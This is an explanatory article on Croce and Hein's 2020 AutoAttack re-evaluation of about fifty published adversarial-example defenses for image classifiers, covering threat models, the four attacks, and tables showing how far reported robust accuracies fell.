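# The 2020 AutoAttack re-evaluation of about fifty published adversarial defenses

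## What does a robust accuracy figure mean, and why were published figures doubted by 2020?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. An image classifier may label a photograph of a truck correctly but call it a frog after changes too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) was an early report of the effect in deep neural networks, and many researchers have since tried to build classifiers that resist it. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the number of papers proposing such defenses at over 200.

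The usual measure of a defense is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter them. The people who propose a defense normally measure this themselves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured it again for more than fifty classifiers from 35 papers, using a fixed set of four attacks that they named AutoAttack. Forty-nine of the classifiers were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. For 48 of these 49, Croce and Hein got a lower figure than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points.

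### The limits on the attacker

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. Its example is an attacker with unlimited freedom, who can replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a frog. In most of this research, the attacker wants any wrong answer and may make any change whose size is at most ε (epsilon). The size depends on the chosen norm, which is a rule for measuring changes.

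A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 values per image, which run from 0 to 255 in whole steps and which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any one value. The common limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 steps. A red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may move all 3,072 values at once. (Some authors use 0.031, which is nearly the same.)

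The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an l2 limit of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every value by about 2.3 steps, or change only one value by 127.

Real attackers do not respect such limits, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model matches real threats poorly. But they argue that it is precise enough to test, and that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

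The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing the white-box case, following an old principle of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

### How an attack searches

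For each image a ten-class classifier computes ten raw scores, called logits, and its answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the correct class is k, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log pₖ = −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.17. If the probability of that class falls to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.2. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase it.

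The gradient gives the direction by listing, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it in a single step, adding ε to every value whose gradient is positive and subtracting ε from every value whose gradient is negative. This fast gradient sign method takes very little computation, and it made one of their networks misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits.

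Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. Under an l-infinity limit the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, k)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Π is the projection, which takes any value that has strayed outside the allowed range and puts it back on the edge. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and another upward step would leave it at 108. Under an l2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change whenever it is longer than ε. Attackers often start from a random point inside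 the allowed set and repeat the run from several such points.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. PGD also took little compute, and by 2020, according to Croce and Hein, most authors relied entirely on PGD or weaker versions of it.

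Defenders also use PGD for adversarial training, in which each round first attacks the training images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as finding the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the maximum over all the changes that the threat model allows. PGD approximates that maximum.

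### True and measured robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change, so an image counts as an error if even one allowed change causes a wrong label. Computing true robust accuracy is usually infeasible for all but small networks. Under a limit of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

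Researchers therefore publish a measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. For a deterministic model on the same images, the measured figure is never below the true one, because every successful attack has produced an actual adversarial example. It can be above the true one, because an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

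One classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained has a clean accuracy of 87.14% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Its reported robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 47.04%, but Croce and Hein measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 44.04%, and a better attack might lower the measured figure further.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true risk and its risk under that attack. A good score can mean that adversarial examples are rare, or only that the attack could not find them. Testing on a sample of images can make measured accuracy too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make it too high. An author who runs ten steps of PGD when a hundred are needed gets a higher accuracy, with no sign that the attack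 was too weak.

A common reason for a failed search is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don help an attacker find them. The gradients may be too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, and a defender can cause this unintentionally, according to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Adversarial training on a one-step attack can cause it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a network trained this way whose loss curved so sharply around an image that the gradient there was a poor guide to how the loss changed farther away.

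*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term, reports a case from adversarial training on handwritten digits. Adversarial examples computed from the defended model's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, while those computed on a substitute, which the attacker had trained to imitate the defended model, fooled it 39% of the time. An attacker with less information should not do better, so the defended model's gradients must have been misleading.

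The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a specific defense by someone who knows how that defense works. Carlini explained the need for it with a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Once someone breaks it, the designer can switch to a shift of 14, and the old attack will fail even though the new cipher is no safer.

### Broken defenses, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. They evaded all ten with adaptive white-box attacks. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, a second network that took the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of the examples that simple attacks produced. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples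 from a stronger attack that did not account for the detector, but it also flagged 28% of normal images, and the adaptive attack defeated it completely.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. They circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially.

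One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate gradients and reduced the figure to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust. The two defenses whose reported accuracy they could not reduce were both forms of adversarial training.

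Uesato and colleagues got much the same result with attacks that need no gradient and instead estimate a direction from the model's outputs. They tested five defenses, all but one of which Athalye and colleagues also examined, and reduced the accuracy of four to below 10%. Two of those four had scored 75% in the original style of evaluation. The fifth defense, adversarial training, again stayed at about 47%.

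Researchers who broke defenses had by then seen the same mistakes often enough to list them, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defenses. They asked authors to state a threat model, test their own defense with adaptive attacks, and release the code and the trained model. They also described checks that can expose a faulty attack. Doubling the number of attack steps should not find many more adversarial examples. A larger ε should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit on the perturbation it should always succeed. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, something is probably masking the gradients. They warned that the items on their checklist were "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defense could pass them all.

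In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they had selected from major conferences. The original evaluations had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. However, they published the outcome for every defense they selected, and almost all of these had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks.

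Re-testing published defenses was slow. Carlini and colleagues recalled that rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses had taken five times as long as attacking them, and estimated that only one paper re-tested older defenses for every ten that proposed a new one. For most defenses, the only robust accuracy figure came from the designers, who had also chosen the attacks, the step sizes and the number of steps.

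Croce and Hein argued that without an independent test, it was very hard to judge a new defense or to tell good ideas from bad ones. Their own experiments showed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They partly blamed PGD, which can fail because of its fixed step size or its cross-entropy loss. But they thought the larger problem was that no existing protocol worked reliably without being retuned for each defense. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein wanted something more modest, a varied set of attacks that needed little computation and had every setting fixed in advance, to serve as the minimum test for any new defense.

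## How does the fixed set of four attacks work?

AutoAttack combines two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which changes the image at random and needs no gradients. In the standard version, from August 2020, every image can go through the following runs.

| Attack | What it searches for | Runs per image |
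|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | any wrong answer | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | a change that favours one chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one per class |
| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that reaches one chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one per class |
| Square Attack | any wrong answer, by trial and error | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

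An iteration is one update of the image, and a query is one image submitted to the classifier. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, the targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores.

### Auto-PGD

Anyone who runs ordinary PGD has to choose a step size. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 iterations with seven different step sizes on four adversarially trained models. With every step size, the loss tended to level off well before the end, so a large number of iterations was poor evidence that an attack was strong.

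Auto-PGD starts with steps large enough to cross the whole allowed set and shortens them only when progress stalls. Each iteration computes

z = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, k)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · (z − xₜ) + (1 − α) · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The step size is now η, and α is a weight fixed at 0.75. The point z is where ordinary PGD would have gone. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move, a term called momentum.

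Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. With ε = 8/255 that is 16 colour levels, so a PGD step this large always reaches an edge. Suppose the first step takes a colour value from 100 to its upper limit of 108 and the gradient then changes sign. Ordinary PGD with the same step size would move it to 92. Auto-PGD moves it down by 12 (three quarters of 16) and up by 2 (a quarter of the previous move of 8), to 98.

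The algorithm reviews the step size only at checkpoints. As fractions of the total number of iterations, these are

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each interval is shorter than the one before it by 0.03 of the total number of iterations, but never shorter than 0.06 of the total. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

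At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (the paper calls this threshold ρ). If the first checkpoint is at iteration 22, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss for the step size to stay the same. Auto-PGD also halves the step size if the previous checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then. This second rule catches a search that cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises for four steps and then falls back to where it started on the fifth, 80% of the steps raise the loss, which meets the 75% threshold even though the search makes no progress.

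After a halving, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, because small steps can only explore the area near their starting point. If every checkpoint triggers a halving, the step size shrinks from 16 colour steps to 8 after iteration 22 and to 1 after iteration 70.

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of iterations, so a longer run also explores for longer. With 1,000 iterations, the step size can first be halved at iteration 220. In the tests, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

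On the same four models, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD for every number of iterations tried. Croce and Hein also compared Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with six variants of PGD, with and without momentum, on 33 models. Auto-PGD gave the lowest robust accuracy for only 23 of them. Against the feature scattering defense, PGD with its step size fixed at 2ε reduced accuracy to 57.3%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 62.0%. The automatic rule is a good default, but it does not always find the best step size.

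### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

A better step size does not help if the loss gives no direction, and the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero when the logits are large. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of a classifier's answers, but it can make the classifier look robust to PGD. An earlier loss from Carlini and Wagner used the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, which avoids the softmax function but still grows with the logits. Croce and Hein divided this difference by another difference:

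DLR = −( zₖ − m ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here zₖ is the logit of the correct class, m is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on are all the logits in descending order. DLR stands for difference of logits ratio.

If a classifier gives a picture of a truck logits of 5 for truck, 3 for car, 1 for ship, 0 for frog and lower values for every other class, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once it is wrong.

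The numerator is the lead of the correct class, which the attack is designed to remove. The denominator cancels the scale, but as a side effect it also makes the loss rise when the third-placed class falls further behind. This pushes the attack toward changes that bring car level with truck and either leave ship where it is or lower it.

The targeted form replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class t:

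targeted DLR = −( zₖ − zₜ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The numerator is now the lead over class t. The denominator also had to change, because if the target were ship, which is in third place, the old denominator would equal the numerator. The loss would then stay at −1, with zero gradient, as long as the order of the classes held. The new denominator replaces the third logit with the average of the third and fourth, so the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and rises to −0.75 if the logit for ship goes from 1 to 2. An attack aimed at ship still succeeds if the classifier outputs car or frog, because any wrong answer counts.

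The choice of loss can greatly affect an attack's strength. In a test on 1,000 images, Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of a defense called bilateral adversarial training to 70.8% with cross-entropy and 41.0% with the untargeted DLR loss. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger against a model that Alayrac and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, reducing accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 62.0% for untargeted DLR. AutoAttack uses both losses because neither is always stronger.

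### FAB

PGD needs a value for ε before it starts. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the tester checks whether that change is within ε. One run therefore gives a result for every ε, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

At each iteration, FAB treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. The boundary between the correct class k and another class j then becomes a flat surface at a distance of

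d = |zⱼ − zₖ| / ‖∇zⱼ − ∇zₖ‖

For an l-infinity limit, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the difference between the two gradients. If truck's score is 2 higher than ship's and this sum is 100, the estimated boundary is 0.02 away, or about 5 colour steps, which is within a limit of 8. The real boundary is curved, so the estimate is reliable only near the current image, and FAB has to recompute it after every move.

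The untargeted version of FAB moves towards the nearest surface, and the targeted version moves towards the surface of its chosen class. FAB finds two points on that surface, the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the second. On CIFAR-10 it overshoots by 5% to help it cross the boundary. The second point pulls the search towards the original image, since the search otherwise tends to go further than necessary.

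Whenever the classifier gets the new image wrong, FAB saves that image if it is the adversarial example closest to the original so far. It then moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there, so it follows the boundary inwards. DeepFool, an older attack, used similar flat approximations but stopped at the first wrong answer without trying to reduce the change. FAB finishes with three quick tests along the line between its best example and the original, which usually reduce the change slightly further.

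Multiplying the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator of the distance formula equally, so FAB takes the same path. Croce and Hein proved this for the whole algorithm. However, FAB still depends on the direction of the gradients. Against a network with the k-winners-take-all activation function, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, untargeted FAB found no adversarial examples and accuracy stayed at its clean level of 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

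### Square Attack

Square Attack needs only the scores that the classifier returns. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, bases the method on random search, an optimisation technique from the 1960s that makes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. Here, a change improves the result if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

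Under an l-infinity limit, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each of the three colours in each stripe by the full ε. Each query then tests a new square at a random position. Within the square, the attack again shifts each colour by +ε or −ε from the original image, using the same sign for that colour at every pixel. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead shrinks and discards it otherwise.

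The squares get smaller as the search goes on. In AutoAttack the first ones cover 80% of the image, or about 29 by 29 pixels of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so the final squares are about 4 pixels wide.

Squares suit this search because most image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack needed an average of 73 queries when it changed squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

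They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier under an l2 limit of 2.5, although it had been adversarially trained for an l-infinity limit. PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%, a clear case of gradient masking.

Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based attacks on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. For the model by Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack alone left 53.1% accuracy, while each of the gradient-based attacks left between 44% and 47%. Square Attack serves mainly as a safeguard in AutoAttack for cases where the other three attacks fail.

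### Fixed settings and the change of August 2020

Croce and Hein call their attacks parameter-free because they chose the parameter values once and used them for every model. These fixed values include the momentum value of 0.75, the 0.75 threshold for successful steps, the checkpoint fractions, FAB's overshoot, the 80% setting for the first squares and the number of iterations. A tester supplies only the norm and ε, which are part of the threat model.

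Fixed settings make figures for different defenses easier to compare, and they prevent a designer from choosing, even by accident, a step size that makes the attack fail. But AutoAttack may do worse on a particular model than an attack tuned to that model, as the feature-scattering result shows for Auto-PGD.

The settings changed once during 2020. In the March version, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss and FAB were all untargeted, and each ran for 100 iterations from five starting points. Square Attack already used 5,000 queries. This version failed to match the reported figure for one model, by Alayrac and colleagues, measuring 56.92% where they had reported 56.30%. Their evaluation had used a targeted attack with 20 starting points for each of the nine wrong classes and 200 steps per run, which required far more computation.

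Croce and Hein then tried targeted versions of their own attacks on seven models. On the five CIFAR-10 models, switching Auto-PGD from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points, with the largest drop on the Alayrac model, from 62.0% to 56.3%. Switching to targeted FAB lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, because the targeted attacks had nine runs and the untargeted ones five. On the two models for handwritten digits, the targeted versions brought almost no benefit, and targeted FAB did slightly worse than untargeted FAB on both.

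In August the targeted versions became the standard, and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy went down to a single run. According to the notes to the code, which Croce and Hein (2020) published as *AutoAttack*, the change was meant to handle datasets with many classes and make the evaluation faster and more accurate. At each iteration, untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit, which means 1,000 gradients on ImageNet, while targeted FAB needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits.

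The August version usually lowered accuracy further than the earlier one. Accuracy fell from 56.92% to 56.03% for the Alayrac model, which is below the reported figure, and from 38.78% to 36.64% for the feature-scattering defense. But it rose from 17.99% to 18.50% for the k-winners-take-all network.

The code also includes a more compute-intensive variant, AutoAttack+, which runs both the untargeted and targeted attacks. Another variant, for randomized defenses, averages gradients over repeated passes.

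### How the four results become one figure

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example for it, which follows the definition of robust accuracy.

In a made-up example with ten images, the classifier gets image 1 wrong before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacks then have the following results on the other nine.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy left |
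|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% |
| Targeted FAB | 2, 4, 6 | 60% |
| Square Attack | 2, 7 | 70% |
| At least one of the four | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

The best single attack leaves 50% of the images unbroken, but only images 8, 9 and 10 survive all four, so the combined figure is 30%. Square Attack is the weakest of the four here, but it still lowers the combined figure because only it breaks image 7. If the other three attacks broke only images that targeted Auto-PGD also breaks, the combined figure would be 50%.

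The four attacks mostly succeed on the same inputs. With the March version, the best single attack on the model by Mądry and colleagues left it with 44.56% accuracy, and all four together left it with 44.29%. The difference was larger for the Alayrac model, which had 58.20% accuracy under the best single attack and 56.92% under all four.

In practice the attacks run one after another, in the order of the table, and each runs only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. This gives the same final figure as running every attack on every image, with less computation. An image that survives all four attacks needs about 9,700 passes through the network. Each iteration of Auto-PGD takes two passes and each iteration of FAB takes three, and Square Attack adds 5,000 queries.

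### What each attack adds

In July 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues examined in *Less Is More?* whether all of this computation is necessary. They ran an ablation, which switches parts of a system on and off to see what each contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three of the models had been adversarially trained. Two of these were convolutional networks of different sizes, trained with additional artificial images, and the third was a vision transformer. The fourth model was a k-winners-take-all network, which they included because its gradients were known to be misleading.

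For each model, they started with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone and added the other attacks in the standard order. They repeated this with and without random starting points and with and without gradient averaging. They tested the adversarially trained models under both an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and an l2 limit of 0.5, for 32 configurations per model, and the k-winners-take-all network under only the l-infinity limit. The table shows the share of images on which the attacks succeeded under the l-infinity limit, with random starting points and no averaging.

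| Model | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | + targeted Auto-PGD | + targeted FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 40.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| k-winners-take-all ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% |

Targeted Auto-PGD added between 1.9 and 3.6 points on the adversarially trained models and 11.1 on the k-winners-take-all network. FAB never added more than one image in 1,000 in any configuration. Square Attack also added no more than that on the adversarially trained models, but it added 9.6 points on the k-winners-take-all network. Random starting points and averaging made hardly any difference on the adversarially trained models.

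FAB and Square Attack took most of the running time. On the WideResNet, the two Auto-PGD attacks took 556 seconds, and the full set took 2,452. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full set for cases where the tester suspects misleading gradients.

The order of the attacks affects these results. FAB ran only on the images that both versions of Auto-PGD had failed to break, so the experiment does not show how well it would have done in second place. There, it might have broken many of the images credited to targeted Auto-PGD. In the March 2020 evaluation, where each attack ran on the whole test set, FAB was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 more often than any other. The sample of four models and 1,000 images from one dataset is also small, as Melis and colleagues acknowledge.

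Their recommendation also depends on knowing in advance which models have misleading gradients, which someone testing an unfamiliar defense may not know. A tester who ran only the two Auto-PGD attacks on the k-winners-take-all network would have missed 96 vulnerable images out of 1,000.

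## Which defenses were tested, and which lost the most?

The 49 deterministic models came from 32 of the 35 papers, counting one software library as a paper. Most of the papers appeared in 2019 or 2020 at large machine learning or computer vision conferences. The threat model was an l-infinity limit for 43 of the models and an l2 limit for the other six.

| Images | Limit on the change | Models |
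|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, ε = 0.031, 4/255 or 0.02 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 2 |
| MNIST | l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 9 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, ε = 0.5 | 5 |
| ImageNet | l2, ε = 3 | 1 |

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as small grey images in ten classes. Its limit of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to about 76 of the 255 brightness steps. That is far more than on CIFAR-10, but a person can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

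Croce and Hein tested each defense at the ε its designers had chosen. This makes the comparison with the reported figure fair, but results at different values of ε do not belong in one ranking.

The other three papers proposed randomized defenses, whose output for the same image can change from run to run. Croce and Hein attacked six classifiers from these papers, three of them under two different limits, which gave nine results. All nine were below the reported figures, seven by more than ten points. The counts in the rest of this section cover only the 49 deterministic models.

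### Where the models and the reported figures came from

Croce and Hein could download 42 of the 49 models already trained. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues sent them two more, Augustin and colleagues sent one, and Mao and colleagues sent one that later became public. Croce and Hein trained the last three themselves with the designers' code.

A retrained network may be weaker than the original, and two of the three retrained models (by Taghanaki and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues) are among those that lost the most. Croce and Hein thank both papers' lead authors for their help, so the retraining did not rely on written descriptions alone. Still, the evidence against these two defenses is a little less direct than it would be if their designers had published the networks.

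Several other authors did not reply, or could not provide a model or code. Croce and Hein believed theirs was the largest independent evaluation of recent defenses at the time, but they did not present it as a complete survey. Nobody knows how the missing defenses would have done, but if researchers with fragile defenses were less willing to share them, the sample makes the field look more robust than it was.

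The reported figures are not always directly comparable with AutoAttack's. Croce and Hein note alongside their code that some designers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, or on a different network trained with the same method. AutoAttack ran on the full test set, which has 10,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

A small drop could come from the choice of images in the subset. If a model's robust accuracy is about 50%, measuring it on a random sample of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, enough to produce a difference of two or three points. But such errors go in both directions, and they cannot explain why nearly every figure fell or why some fell by thirty points.

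The comparison is even rougher for JEM, a family of classifiers that is one of the randomized defenses. Its designers had published curves of robust accuracy against ε, but not exact values at the limits used in the re-evaluation, so Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the "reported" figures from tables in a later version of the JEM paper.

The robust accuracy reported for a defense was also not always the lowest known. Mądry and colleagues had invited other researchers to attack their CIFAR-10 model in a public challenge, and by March 2020 the best entry had lowered its robust accuracy from the 47.04% they first reported to 44.03%. Specialists therefore learned almost nothing new about that model when AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%, but the result showed that a fixed procedure could nearly match the best entry without being tuned for the model. For most of the other defenses, nobody had run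 a comparable public contest.

### How large the drops were

The drop is the reported figure minus the AutoAttack figure, in percentage points.

| Change from the reported figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.03 points | 1 |
| Drop of less than 4 points | 24 |
| Drop of 4 to 10 points | 11 |
| Drop of 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Drop of more than 30 points | 8 |

The median drop is 3.92 points, but the mean is about 10.5 because 13 models account for more than three-quarters of all the points lost. Among the other models, the largest drop is 9.15 points, for a CIFAR-100 model by Rice and colleagues.

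AutoAttack lowered 48 of the 49 figures, but that count includes very small drops. An l2 model by Ding and colleagues, for example, went from 66.18% to 66.09%, a difference of nine images in 10,000. Judging by the median, a typical figure from this period was probably a few points too high. About one in four figures in this sample had a much larger error.

That share depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The first version of the evaluation, from March 2020, covered 33 deterministic models, of which 13 lost more than ten points and eight lost more than thirty. None of the 16 models that Croce and Hein added for the final version lost more than ten points, so the share fell from 39% to 27%. The additions included all six l2 models, both CIFAR-100 models and the two ImageNet models. The ImageNet models lost 5.78 and 6.79 points. All 13 drops above ten points were under an l-infinity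 limit, 12 on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST.

The published paper gives one exception in its abstract and results, but its introduction has "all except two". The count of two is probably left over from the first version. The March attacks had failed to match the reported figure for the model by Alayrac and colleagues, and the enlarged sample included another model, by Qin and colleagues, with an unusually low reported figure. After the August switch to targeted attacks, only the Qin model remained an exception.

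### The thirteen large drops

The 13 models came from ten papers, and the ideas in them had little in common.

Several of the papers modified adversarial training. Wang and Zhang altered the labels as well as the images during training, a method they called bilateral adversarial training. Zhang and Wang proposed feature scattering, which chooses the changes for a whole batch of training images together. Zhang and Xu moved each training image towards an image of another class and blended the labels to match. Kim and Wang called their variant sensible adversarial learning.

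Others changed the network or what it learns. Xiao and colleagues built the k-winners-take-all network. Taghanaki and colleagues added a mapping meant to dampen the effect of small changes on a network's internal features, and Mustafa and colleagues pushed the internal features of different classes apart. Chan and colleagues trained a network so that its gradients would look like natural images. Pang and colleagues published two defenses, each with and without adversarial training. In 2019 they trained three networks together to differ from one another, and in 2020 they replaced the usual softmax cross-entropy loss.

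| Defense | Clean accuracy | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop | Share of reported figure lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% | 64.25 | 100% |
| Wang and Zhang, higher claim | 92.82% | 66.9% | 29.07%* | 37.83* | 57% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 | 65% |
| Pang and colleagues 2019, higher claim | 91.22% | 34.0% | 1.02% | 32.98 | 97% |
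| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 | 47% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 | 99% |
| Pang and colleagues 2020, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.40 | 100% |
| Pang and colleagues 2019, lower claim | 93.44% | 30.4% | 0.00% | 30.40 | 100% |
| Wang and Zhang, lower claim | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 | 50% |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 | 40% |
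| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 | 40% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.24 | 98% |
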